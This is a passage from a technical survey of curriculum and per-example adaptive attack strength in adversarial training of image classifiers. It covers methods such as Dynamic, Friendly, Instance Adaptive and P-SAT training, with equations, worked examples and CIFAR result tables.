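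Clean accuracy rises by 6.1 points in the small network and falls by 9.9 in the wide one, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The wide network's baseline may be part of the reason. Its clean and PGD-20 accuracies are identical to those that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, so Wang and colleagues probably copied them instead of retraining the network. The small-network comparison is better controlled, but an eight-layer network has little spare capacity and may benefit more from early training on weaker attacks.

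Wang and colleagues also tested the small networks with black-box attacks. The curriculum network scored 71.1% to 71.9% and the PGD-trained one 65.6% to 66.1%. Both stayed within about 1.3 points of their clean accuracy, so the gap mostly reflects the difference in clean accuracy, though Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that weak early attacks improve final robustness. On MNIST, the curriculum raised clean accuracy by one point and left accuracy under PGD-20 and Carlini–Wagner attacks within 0.1 points of the baseline.

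The 2025 comparison uses a weak baseline. Its PGD-trained network scores 35.70% under AutoAttack, almost 18 points less than Rice and colleagues' network. The curriculum network scores 1.1 points below that baseline, a difference that could easily come from the training settings. The gap was larger under PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 10/255, which is slightly above the training budget. In that test, the curriculum network scored 29.20% and the PGD-trained one 32.02%.

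*Ignition Phase* also tested a simpler schedule that trains on clean images first and then switches directly to the full attack. It reached 72.41% clean accuracy and 36.57% under AutoAttack. Its gain in clean accuracy was nearly the same as CAT's, and it was slightly more robust than both CAT and plain PGD training, so CAT's intermediate stages may contribute little.

A curriculum based only on the number of attack steps has raised accuracy on clean images in some settings and lowered it sharply in another. No comparison on CIFAR-10 has shown it to improve robustness by more than a fraction of a point under the strongest attack tested. These results support a weaker claim than that of Bai and colleagues, who write that curricula improve clean accuracy while preserving robustness.

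## Scheduling attack strength over the course of training

The number of attack steps is a crude measure of difficulty, because ten steps can come close to the worst perturbation for one image but not for another. Wang and colleagues instead schedule how closely the attack must converge. Other curricula raise the budget ε gradually or skip the attack for the first part of training.

### Measuring convergence with FOSC

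Wang and colleagues' measure is the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which they adapted from a convergence test for constrained optimisation called the Frank–Wolfe gap. Let x₀ be the original image, x_k the image after k attack steps, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x_k. FOSC is the largest further rise in the loss that a linear approximation at x_k predicts anywhere within the budget:

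$$c(x_k)=\max_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \langle x-x_k,\ g\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. To find the maximum, write x − x_k as (x − x₀) − (x_k − x₀). Only the first bracket depends on x. Its inner product with g is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient, as in FGSM, and this gives ε‖g‖₁. The closed form is therefore

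$$c(x_k)=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1-\langle x_k-x_0,\ g\rangle$$

Suppose an image has two values, ε is 0.1 and g is (2, −1), so ε‖g‖₁ is 0.3. If the attack has moved the image by (0.1, 0.05), the inner product is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 and FOSC is 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. The first value is already at the correct edge of its allowed range. The second has moved up by 0.05 instead of down by 0.1, and this gap of 0.15, multiplied by a slope of 1, accounts for the whole FOSC. If the attack has moved the image by (0.1, −0.1), the inner product is 0.3 and FOSC is zero.

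FOSC is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, which can happen at a maximum inside the allowed region, at a minimum, or at a point where the network's gradients have vanished. In the earlier example of a network whose scores were all multiplied by 100, the gradient rounds to zero at the clean image, so FOSC is zero before the attack has moved. A low value is therefore evidence of a strong attack only if the network does not mask its gradients.

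Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and sorted attacked test images into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. The network had lower accuracy and higher loss on the groups closer to zero, and both relationships were roughly linear. Loss is a poor measure of convergence because its maximum differs from image to image. A loss of 3 may be the maximum for one image and well below the maximum for another, whereas FOSC approaches zero for both as the attack converges.

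FOSC values also differed between training runs with almost identical loss distributions. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 20 attack steps and varied the step size from ε/8 to ε. Steps of ε/2 and ε/4 produced the most robust networks, and the FOSC values in those runs were more concentrated near zero.

In ordinary PGD training, FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. Wang and colleagues inferred that the network overfits to strong examples early on. But FOSC is proportional to the gradient, so if an early network's loss barely responds to the input, FOSC would be low even for a weak attack.

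Their experiment with FGSM in the first 20 of 120 epochs provides more direct evidence. Using FGSM early improved both the final network's robustness and the convergence of the later PGD attacks. Late in training, more than 35% of examples had FOSC below 0.1, compared with less than 30% without early FGSM. The FGSM perturbations were full-size, so the examples were weaker because they had converged poorly.

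### Dynamic Adversarial Training

Dynamic Adversarial Training, Wang and colleagues' method, sets a FOSC target that falls linearly to zero:

$$c_t=\max\left(c_{\max}-\frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\ 0\right)$$

t is the epoch and T′ is the epoch at which the target reaches zero. On CIFAR-10, c_max is 0.5 and T′ is 100 out of 120 epochs. PGD runs for up to ten steps of size ε/4, and stops early on any image whose FOSC has dropped to the target. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality reversed, but the text and the comment beside it describe the version given here.) In the last 20 epochs the target is zero and the method is practically the same as plain PGD adversarial training.

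If the loss for a CIFAR-10 image has a slope of 0.01 in each of the 3,072 input values, the gradient stays constant and the attack has no random start, then FOSC is 0.96 at the clean image and falls by 0.24 with each step. The target is just under 0.5 in the first few epochs, so the attack stops after two steps. It then needs three steps until about epoch 52 and four after that. An image that the network classifies more confidently, with slopes of 0.001, gets only one step until epoch 85. The schedule therefore attacks easy images more weakly than hard ones for most of training, although all images have the same target.

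Checking FOSC adds little computation because PGD already computes the gradient. Early stopping may also save little computation, since the attack on a batch continues until the last image has finished.

These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, all at 8/255:

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers | PGD-AT | 66.31 | 48.65 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
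| Eight layers | Dynamic | 72.17 | 52.81 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| Wide ResNet | PGD-AT (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Wide ResNet | Dynamic | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

Dynamic training did better than CAT's curriculum of increasing step counts, which had gained almost nothing under PGD-20. Dynamic training's advantage over PGD training shrank as the attack got stronger. On the wide network it was 7.4 points under FGSM, 2.9 under PGD-20 and 0.5 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower than with PGD training. The gains also shrank when Wang and colleagues trained and tested at lower perturbation budgets, down to 2/255, where plain PGD solves the inner maximisation well.

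Dynamic training lost its advantage over plain PGD training under AutoAttack. Sitawarin and colleagues retrained both methods on a wide ResNet and measured robust accuracy of 45.38% for Dynamic training and 49.72% for plain PGD training. Clean accuracy was similar, at 86.72% and 86.18%. They selected the best checkpoint of each run on validation images, so robust overfitting could not lower the baseline's robust accuracy, as it may have done in the earlier comparison.

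The schedule's timing may have contributed to the loss. Sitawarin and colleagues lowered the FOSC target to zero over 80 of 100 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 40, when the target was still 0.25. Robust accuracy usually peaks soon after the first cut, when the network was still training on attacks that were stopped early. On other datasets and at larger budgets, they found that Dynamic training became more robust when the target reached zero earlier.

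Dynamic training helped much more where plain PGD training failed completely. On MNIST with a budget of 0.45, almost half the range from black to white, Sitawarin and colleagues' PGD-trained network gave every image the same scores and classified 11.22% correctly. Dynamic training reached 97.98% clean accuracy and 65.71% under AutoAttack. PGD training failed at budgets of 0.35 or more with every combination of optimiser, learning rate and random seed they tried. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, however, plain PGD training still worked and was almost five points more robust than Dynamic training.

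### Raising the budget

A more direct way to weaken early attacks is to reduce ε. Liu and colleagues borrowed the idea from learning-rate warm-up, in which training starts with small updates and then enlarges them. In its linear form, their schedule sets the budget in epoch d of a period of D epochs to

$$\varepsilon(d)=\min\left\{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{target}},\ \max\left\{0,\ \varepsilon_{\min}+(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\frac{d}{D}\right\}\right\}$$

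With ε_min = 0, ε_max = 12/255, a target of 8/255 and a period of 15 epochs, the budget reaches 4/255 after five epochs and 8/255 after ten, then stays there for the last five. Setting ε_max above the target lets the network train at the target strength for part of the period. Liu and colleagues also repeat the rise in cycles, which they call periodic adversarial scheduling.

The warm-up addresses the cause of stalling they identified, because their limit of 2εC on sudden changes in the weight gradient shrinks in proportion to the perturbation budget ε. On MNIST, it made the final robust error less sensitive to the learning rate. Unlike a clean start, it doesn't reduce computation, since a PGD step takes the same amount at any budget.

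*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) similarly raises ε by 0.01 per epoch on MNIST, reaching 0.3 after 30 epochs. A sudden jump in the training loss can also show when to stop, because it means ε has grown beyond what the network can learn to resist. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports that linear and exponential schedules with various settings led to either poor robust accuracy or overfitting.

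Later work tends to use a rising budget as one component among several. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* raises an upper limit on ε for the whole dataset, while a separate rule sets the strength for each image below that limit. To lose less clean accuracy, *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) trains at 4/255 until epoch 80 and then switches to individual budgets for each image. Neither combination shows how much a rising budget would achieve alone.

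A rising budget has a clearer purpose in fine-tuning, when a network pretrained on ordinary images has to learn a new task and robustness at the same time. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) found that attacks delay learning of the new task, that stronger attacks delay it longer, and that longer delays were associated with worse final results. Its remedy is again to schedule ε. In tests with one transformer on photographs of cars and aircraft, AutoAttack gave results close to those of APGD, the gradient-based attack used in the main evaluation, so the measured robustness probably does not depend on gradient masking.

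### A budget schedule in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each situation, and an attacker can perturb what the agent observes. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) applies a budget schedule to a simulated drone that flies to a target through moving traffic. The motivating threat is satellite-navigation spoofing, in which false signals cause the drone to miscalculate its position.

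One curriculum starts with a drone policy already trained against disturbances to its actions. PGD then perturbs the policy's observations with a budget that rises from 2.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.25. These perturbations are large, as the drone starts only about 13 units from its target. At each stage, training also limits changes to the critic, the network that predicts future reward. The critic's temporal-difference error is the gap between its prediction and the sum of the reward received and its prediction for the next step. The training loss penalises the distance between the distribution of these errors and the distribution from the previous stage, so that the critic does not forget what it learned under weaker attacks.

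Panda and colleagues kept the version from the stage with a budget of 4.0 and tested it against spoofing that shifted the drone's position by a constant amount, a kind of attack never included in training. It completed 99% to 100% of its missions across the traffic levels tested, compared with 20% to 24% for the best robust baseline. Under a second kind of spoofing, which made obstacles seem further away than they were, its median number of steps to the target was up to 22% lower than the best robust baseline's.

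A mission counted as successful if the drone arrived within 500 steps, whether or not it avoided every conflict on the way. A policy without any robust training also did better than several of the robust baselines under constant spoofing, so those baselines are easy to beat. The comparison tests the method as a whole and does not separate the effect of the rising budget from that of the penalty on the critic. Panda and colleagues also compared versions at 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0 and chose 4.0 for its performance in the navigation task.

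### Starting on clean data

The simplest schedule keeps the budget at zero for some epochs and then jumps to full strength. *Ignition Phase* trains on clean CIFAR-10 images for 20 epochs and on PGD examples for the remaining 80. The idea is that the network first learns features that separate the classes, so adversarial training then only has to make them robust. Robust accuracy rose steeply within about five epochs of the switch.

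The paper also adds the clean start to three other methods. These are TRADES, MART, which gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies, and ADT, which trains against a distribution of perturbations for each image. The following CIFAR-10 accuracies are in per cent:

| Method | Clean accuracy, attacks throughout | Clean accuracy, clean start | AutoAttack, attacks throughout | AutoAttack, clean start |
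|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 70.16 | 72.97 | 36.23 | 36.21 |
| TRADES | 72.07 | 77.85 | 19.61 | 21.91 |
| ADT | 69.55 | 72.31 | 34.76 | 35.38 |
| MART | 68.92 | 69.22 | 32.27 | 33.74 |

For PGD training, the clean start raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points and left robust accuracy unchanged. On the paper's hardware, a clean epoch took 19 seconds and an epoch with 20-step PGD took 124, so replacing 20 of the 100 epochs shortened training by about 35 minutes, or 17%.

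The length of the clean phase matters little up to 30 epochs. With 10, 20 or 30 clean epochs, robust accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the run with none. It was one point lower with 40 clean epochs. With 60, robust accuracy was five points lower and clean accuracy more than five. A network that switches to adversarial training too late seems to have too little time left to achieve good clean or robust accuracy.

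All of these networks, including the plain PGD baseline, are as weak for their time as those in the paper's comparison with CAT. TRADES scores only 23.65% under PGD-20, less than half of what Zhang and colleagues had reached on a larger network. A modification that helps a badly tuned run might not help a well-tuned one. The main comparison also uses the final checkpoint of each run, so the clean start may help only because it leaves fewer epochs to overfit. The paper does not report plain PGD training for 80 epochs, which would have been a useful control and would have saved slightly more time (20%).

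The clean-accuracy gain of 2.8 points is also the largest of the paper's three CIFAR-10 comparisons. The other two found gains of 1.7 and 1.4 points, with robust accuracy 0.5 and 0.9 points higher, respectively. The plain PGD baseline's clean accuracy varies from 67.5% to 71.0% between the paper's tables, perhaps because the networks differ. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.4. The time saving is the most dependable result, because it follows directly from how long each epoch takes.

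### What the convergence theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues support Dynamic training with a theorem. Let L_S be the average worst-case loss over the training set, and suppose that every training example has a FOSC of at most δ. After T updates with a suitable learning rate,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\big\|\nabla L_S(\theta^t)\big\|_2^2\ \le\ \frac{4\sigma\sqrt{L\Delta}}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{2\delta}{\mu}\,L_{\theta x}^2$$

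The left side is the average squared gradient with respect to the weights, which is small when training has nearly converged. On the right, σ² bounds the noise from using small batches, Δ is the gap between the initial loss and its minimum, and L measures how fast the gradient of L_S can change. Quadrupling T halves the first term. The second term does not shrink with training and contains L_θx, the Lipschitz constant of the weight gradient with respect to the input, and μ, which describes the shape of the loss.

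The theorem assumes that the loss is μ-strongly concave in the input, meaning that within the budget it curves downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least μ and has a single maximum. An adversarial example whose FOSC is at most δ then lies within √(δ/μ) of that maximum. With μ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the attack is at most 0.1 away from the worst perturbation, and training on it gives nearly the correct weight gradient.

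No ReLU network satisfies this assumption of strong concavity. Such a network divides the input space into pieces, and its scores are linear in the input within each piece. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so the loss is convex in the input within each piece. Mądry and colleagues' experiment with 100,000 restarts also found many separate maxima, where strong concavity would allow only one. Wang and colleagues justify the assumption by citing work on distributionally robust training, in which the attacker's objective includes a penalty that grows with the square of the perturbation. A large enough penalty makes that objective concave, but PGD adversarial training has no such penalty, only a fixed limit on the perturbation's size.

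Even if the assumption held, the theorem would not favour a curriculum. The error term grows with δ, and the proof sums this error over all updates, so with a changing target the bound depends on the target's average. The bound is lowest when the attack converges fully from the first epoch. A small gradient also does not imply a robust network. For the linear classifiers that Liu and colleagues studied, zero weights are optimal under a large budget, and the gradient is zero there too.

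### Bounding the last round by the average

Shi and Liu offer a theory that does bear on the order of the attacks. They treat training as a series of rounds. In each round the attacker generates new examples against the current network, and the network then updates on them. Leaving out the terms for sampling error, their bound has the form

$$e_{\mathrm{final}}\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat e_t\ +\ \frac{C}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}t\,\Delta_t$$

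The left side is the final network's expected loss under attack, and ê_t is the training loss in round t, after the update. Δ_t is the Wasserstein distance between the adversarial examples of rounds t − 1 and t, which is the smallest average distance one set must move to match the other. C depends on the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the network.

The factor t comes from comparing the last round with each earlier one. If every update lowers the loss on the examples it trains on, the loss can rise between rounds only because the examples shift. The last round's loss can therefore exceed that of round 5, for example, by at most C times the sum of all shifts after round 5. Averaging these comparisons over all rounds counts the shift in round t once for each of the t rounds before it, so a late shift raises the bound more than an early shift of the same size.

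*Ignition Phase* adapts this argument to the clean start but begins with a different step. It states that the risk (expected loss) in the last round is at most the average risk over all rounds. This is true if the risk falls during training, but it can fail when later rounds are harder, as they are by design in a curriculum. For example, if the risks in three rounds are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the last risk is 0.6 and the average is 0.4.

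The paper then adds a term for the shifts between rounds, citing Shi and Liu, but leaves out the factor t. The paper's own schedule is a counterexample. Suppose the risk is 0.1 in the 20 clean rounds, and the switch to PGD raises it by 0.5 to 0.6 for the remaining 80. The average risk is 0.5. Without the factor, the switch adds only 0.5/100, so the bound is 0.505, which is below the final risk of 0.6. With the factor, the switch adds 20 × 0.5/100 = 0.1, and the bound is exactly 0.6. The theoretical argument for the clean start is therefore invalid as it stands, although this doesn't affect the paper's measurements.

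Shi and Liu's own bound includes the factor, but whether it supports using a curriculum depends on how the adversarial examples move. If they stay on the same side of each image from round to round, Δ_t is the increase in the perturbation's size. The sum of tΔ_t, divided by T, then equals the final budget minus the average budget. This difference is zero for a constant budget, half the final budget for a linear rise from zero, and a fifth of it for a clean start of 20 epochs in 100, so in this case the curriculum makes the term larger.

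If the examples instead jump to the opposite side of the image in each round, Δ_t is the sum of two successive budgets, so keeping the early budgets small reduces it. Shi and Liu argue that early training resembles this second case, and in most of their runs their measure of this volatility fell as training went on. But the early shifts that a curriculum removes also have the smallest weights.

The bound is probably too loose to predict anything about a real network. If the examples move by an average of 0.001 per round over 10,000 rounds, the sum of tΔ_t divided by T is about 5, and the bound multiplies this by a constant that grows with the network's Lipschitz constant. Shi and Liu found that the sum was smaller for Friendly Adversarial Training than for plain PGD training on both CIFAR datasets and with two networks. They did not measure it for a linear rise in ε or for a clean start.

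## Setting the attack strength example by example

A schedule applies the same setting to every training image in a given epoch, although images differ in how much change they can withstand. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) shows a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird that has images of deer within the usual budget of 8/255. A network that labels every image within that budget as a bird would misclassify any real photograph of a deer in that range.

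CIFAR-10 contains no such deer. Yang and colleagues measured that its training images of different classes are far enough apart that budgets of 8/255 around any two of them cannot overlap. The case for varying the budget is stronger if it is based on the network's own decision boundary, which can be much closer to an image than 8/255.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, analyse what adversarial training does to an image whose decision boundary is closer than the attack budget. Suppose the wrong class starts 2 points behind the correct class and gains 1 point for each brightness level an attacker moves the image in one direction. The boundary is then 2 levels away, and at a budget of 8 levels the wrong class leads by 6 points. After a training update, the wrong class might start only 0.5 points behind but gain only 0.5 points per level. Its lead at 8 levels falls to 3.5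 points, which lowers the training loss, but the boundary has moved from 2 levels away to 1.

Their theorem takes the score gap as the loss. When the budget is smaller than the distance to the boundary, an update that lowers the worst-case loss raises a lower bound on that distance. When the budget is larger, the update raises only an upper bound, and the distance itself may shrink. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, and 37.8% of the sampled training images still lay within 0.05 of the boundary at the end.

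Training with a large budget can also reduce robustness on test images when the network fits the training images. In *CAT* (unrelated to Cai and colleagues' method of the same abbreviation), Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) trained a 16-layer network at budgets of 0.01 and 0.03 and attacked both versions at 0.01. Both exceeded 99% robust accuracy on the training images, but on test images the version trained at 0.01 reached 69.8% and the version trained at 0.03 reached 66.0%.

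### Budgets that adapt to each image

Ding and colleagues' Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training tries to attack each image exactly at the decision boundary. PGD first finds a perturbation at a preliminary budget, and a bisection search then lengthens or shortens it until the prediction is about to change. If the resulting distance is below a limit, here 32/255, the network trains on the image with that perturbation. Images it already misclassifies enter training unperturbed. Training also includes an ordinary clean loss on every image, because without it the loss around the images became so flat that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

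Balaji and colleagues' Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training keeps a separate perturbation budget for each image and adjusts it every epoch. It first attacks the image with slightly more than the current budget. If the network withstands this attack, the budget grows by a fixed amount. If the network withstands only an attack at the current budget, the budget stays the same. Otherwise, it shrinks. The first ten epochs use one budget for all images, because an untrained network fails on nearly every image and the individual budgets would shrink towards zero. As written, the algorithm needs up to two extra attacks per image before the one it trains on.

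Cheng and colleagues' Customized Adversarial Training starts every budget at zero. It raises an image's budget by 0.005, or about 1.3 levels, whenever an attack at the raised budget fails, up to a maximum of 8/255. The budget never shrinks. The method also changes the label, on the argument that an image perturbed to the boundary between two classes should get a probability of 50% for each, not 100% for one. The new target is

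$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

where y_i gives the correct class all the probability, u is a random set of class probabilities and c is 10. At the full budget of 8/255, the target gives the correct class 69% plus its random share, or about 72% on average.

These are the results that each paper reported for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent. The attacks differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

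| Method | Clean, PGD-AT | Clean, method | Robust, PGD-AT | Robust, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 85.14 | 84.36 | 46.47 | 47.18 |
| Instance Adaptive | 86.85 | 91.34 | 44.84 | 46.54 |
| Customized, mixed loss | 87.30 | 89.61 | 52.68 | 73.16 |

MMA gained more at budgets beyond the usual one. At 16/255, its robust accuracy was 18.9%, compared with 12.3% for PGD training at 8/255. A TRADES network did better than MMA at the usual budget, with 52.9% in the same test. An image counted as robust only if the network classified it correctly under PGD from ten random starts and under adversarial examples made against 31 other networks. On 100 images, the gradient-free SPSA attack never succeeded where PGD had failed.

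Ding and colleagues' theory also predicts that training with a large fixed budget should work better after starting with smaller ones. Their PGD training at 24/255 failed, with 10.9% clean accuracy. Raising the budget evenly from zero to 24/255 over 50 epochs gave 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% robust accuracy at 8/255. That schedule is the same for every image, so avoiding the failure does not require individual budgets.

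Instance Adaptive training mostly improved clean accuracy. On an 18-layer ResNet, clean accuracy rose by 4.1 points and accuracy under 1,000-step PGD fell by 1.2. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by about nine points and robust accuracy fell by one to three. Lowering a fixed budget also trades robustness for clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained CIFAR networks at every fixed budget from 1/255 to 8/255. Their method did better than the resulting trade-off curve. The evidence is weaker on ImageNet, where the only adversarially trained baseline had a fixed budget of 16/255. With a 50-layer ResNet, the method raised clean accuracy from 51.0% to 62.7% but lowered robust accuracy at 16/255 from 35.8% to 22.7%. A smaller fixed budget might have had much the same effect.

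Smaller budgets for hard images may also reduce robust overfitting. According to *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), these budgets keep the network from fitting hard image-label pairs in the training set.

### Stopping PGD soon after a misclassification

Friendly Adversarial Training needs no stored budgets. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, a different team from the one behind TRADES, look for a perturbation that fools the network by only a small amount ρ. Among all permitted perturbations x̃ whose loss for the correct label y exceeds the loss for the predicted label by at least ρ, they want the one with the lowest loss:

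$$\min_{\|\tilde x-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\tilde x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\tilde x,y)-\min_{y'}L(\tilde x,y')\ge\rho$$

The method runs PGD for up to ten steps, stopping τ steps after the network first misclassifies the image. If τ is 1 and the network first fails after the third step, the attack takes four steps. If τ is 0, an image that the network misclassifies before any attack stays unperturbed. If the network never misclassifies the image, the attack takes all ten steps, as in plain PGD training.

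Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid what they call cross-over mixture, in which full-strength attacks push images far into the regions of other classes. They trained a small network on clean images of birds and deer, then added adversarial examples. In the network's second-to-last layer, 20-step PGD thoroughly mixed the two classes, while PGD with τ = 0 kept them mostly apart.

The method produces a curriculum without a fixed schedule, because the attack needs more steps to fool a more robust network. The average number of steps rose during training and jumped when the learning rate fell. Zhang and colleagues also recommend raising τ by hand. Raising it beyond 2 kept lowering clean accuracy while robust accuracy levelled off, so in their main experiment they started τ at 0 and raised it by one at epochs 50 and 90.

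These are their CIFAR-10 results on wide networks, tested at a budget of 0.031 and in per cent. The TRADES rows use a slightly deeper network than the others:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| Friendly, trained at 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
| Friendly, trained at 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 54.47 |
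| Friendly TRADES, trained at 8/255 | 86.60 | 55.98 | 54.29 |
| Friendly TRADES, trained at 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.12 | 54.36 |

At the same training budget, stopping early adds about two points of clean accuracy and changes robust accuracy by less than one point. The friendly version also still worked at training budgets above about 0.06, where plain PGD training of an 18-layer ResNet broke down. However, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack fell once the training budget exceeded about 0.075, even as accuracy under PGD kept rising. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the PGD examples used in training and those that the Carlini–Wagner attack finds.

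The baseline was again Mądry and colleagues' published result, and the friendly networks came from the last epoch. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), by some of the same researchers, retrained both methods and compared their best checkpoints. Friendly training had 89.16% clean accuracy, against 86.92% for plain PGD training, and the two were within a point of each other under PGD-20. Under a stronger PGD attack with 40 steps and five random starts, friendly training scored 46.14% and plain PGD training 51.28%. At the last epoch, the two methods were 0.3 points apart under the same strong attack. Whether stopping PGD early during training reduces robustness therefore depends on the checkpoint and the attack used for evaluation.

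### One formula for several curricula

Sitawarin and colleagues describe most of these methods with a single constrained loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\psi(x+\delta)\le\lambda$$

The function ψ measures difficulty, and the limit λ rises during training until it no longer restricts the attack. If ψ is the size of the perturbation, the formula describes a rising budget. Dynamic Adversarial Training also fits the formula, with ψ based on FOSC. Instance Adaptive and Customized training both approximate a rule that the perturbed image may reach the decision boundary but not cross it. However, no formula for ψ expresses CAT's number of attack steps.

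Their own method, P-SAT, measures difficulty by the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. This gap is −1 for an image that the network classifies correctly with full confidence, 0 at the decision boundary and 1 for a fully confident mistake. With two classes, if the correct class has probability p, the gap is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Requiring it to be at most λ means that p is at least (1 − λ)/2, which caps the cross-entropy loss:

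$$L(x+\delta)\;\le\;-\log\frac{1-\lambda}{2}$$

| λ | Lowest probability of the correct class | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0 | No limit |

The attack stops at the decision boundary when λ = 0, much like friendly training with τ = 0, and the method becomes plain PGD training when λ = 1. One schedule keeps λ at 0 until epoch 30, then raises it linearly to 1 by epoch 70.

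For two classes, Sitawarin and colleagues prove that stopping PGD at the cap solves the constrained problem, because no permitted perturbation has a higher loss. If PGD never reaches the cap, the problem is the ordinary inner maximisation, and PGD may end at a local maximum as usual. The proof doesn't extend to ten classes, where the cap depends on the perturbation, so early stopping is a heuristic in that case. For example, the loss at the decision boundary is 0.69 if the two leading classes each have a probability of 0.5, but 1.20 if they each have a probability of 0.3. The algorithm also checks the gap only before each step, so the last step can overshoot the limit.

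H-SAT, the second method, uses the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, whereas CURE uses the Hessian with respect to the pixels. The largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Computing it at every attack step would take far too long, so H-SAT estimates it from how the loss changes after a small move of the weights along their gradient. These estimates vary too much between networks for a fixed limit to work, so λ instead sets the share of the batch that each attack step perturbs. At λ = 0.8, each step perturbs only the 80% of images with the smallest estimated eigenvalues. H-SAT still takes about 50% more computation than plain PGD training, while P-SAT is slightly faster than plain PGD training.

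The eigenvalue is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. For the two-class cross-entropy loss, the second derivative with respect to the score gap is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. It is 0.25 at the decision boundary but about 0.01 both for an easy image with p = 0.99 and for a badly misclassified one with p = 0.01. A low limit on the eigenvalue can therefore let through some of the hardest examples.

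### Sharpness in weight space

Sitawarin and colleagues link curricula to smoothness through a bound from Liu and colleagues, whose explanation of stalled training relied on its second term. Let L_ε(θ) be the worst loss within the budget when the weights are θ. For any two sets of weights,

$$\|\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|_2\;\le\;L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|_2+2\,\varepsilon\,L_{\theta x}$$

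L_θθ limits how fast the weight gradient of the ordinary loss changes with the weights, and L_θx limits how fast it changes with the input. The factor of 2 arises because the two sets of weights can have different worst-case perturbed images, each within ε of the original and so up to 2ε apart. Both constants use the ℓ2 norm, so ε here is an ℓ2 length.

Suppose L_θθ is 10, L_θx is 5, ε is 0.1 and an update moves the weights by 0.01. The first term is then 0.1 and the second is 1. An update ten times smaller reduces the first term to 0.01 but leaves the second at 1, so the gradient may still jump. The second term is proportional to the product of ε and L_θx, so starting training with ε at 0.01 reduces it to 0.1. A smoothness penalty could achieve the same reduction by lowering L_θx from 5 to 0.5.

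It is less clear how far a Lipschitz penalty lowers L_θx, because such penalties limit the slope of the scores or of the loss, not the change in the weight gradient. For a linear two-class model with weights w, the corresponding quantity at the decision boundary is at most 0.25·‖x‖₂‖w‖₂ + 0.5. If the input has length 10 and the weights have length 2, this bound is 5.5. Halving the weights lowers the bound to 3, but no penalty on the weights can remove the 0.5.

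The bound is also only an upper limit on sharpness, so lowering it doesn't guarantee a smoother loss. Sitawarin and colleagues consider it loose and hard to compute, so H-SAT uses the Hessian at the current weights instead. But they calculate that Hessian with the adversarial example held fixed, which leaves out the jumps between perturbations that produce the 2ε term.

Late in training on CIFAR-10, P-SAT had the smallest Hessian eigenvalues, and so the smoothest loss, followed by H-SAT and then plain PGD training. The reported gap between robust accuracy on training and test images was 2.08 points for H-SAT, 2.33 for P-SAT and 2.42 for plain PGD training. This contradicts the paper's claim that the gap follows the same order as the eigenvalues. The difference between P-SAT and plain PGD training was also well within the margin of error.

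### The results under AutoAttack

Sitawarin and colleagues tested all their networks with AutoAttack. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, in per cent:

| Training | CIFAR-10, small ResNet | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, small ResNet | CIFAR-100, wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 80.67 / 45.19 | 86.18 / 49.72 | 51.76 / 21.93 | 60.77 / 24.54 |
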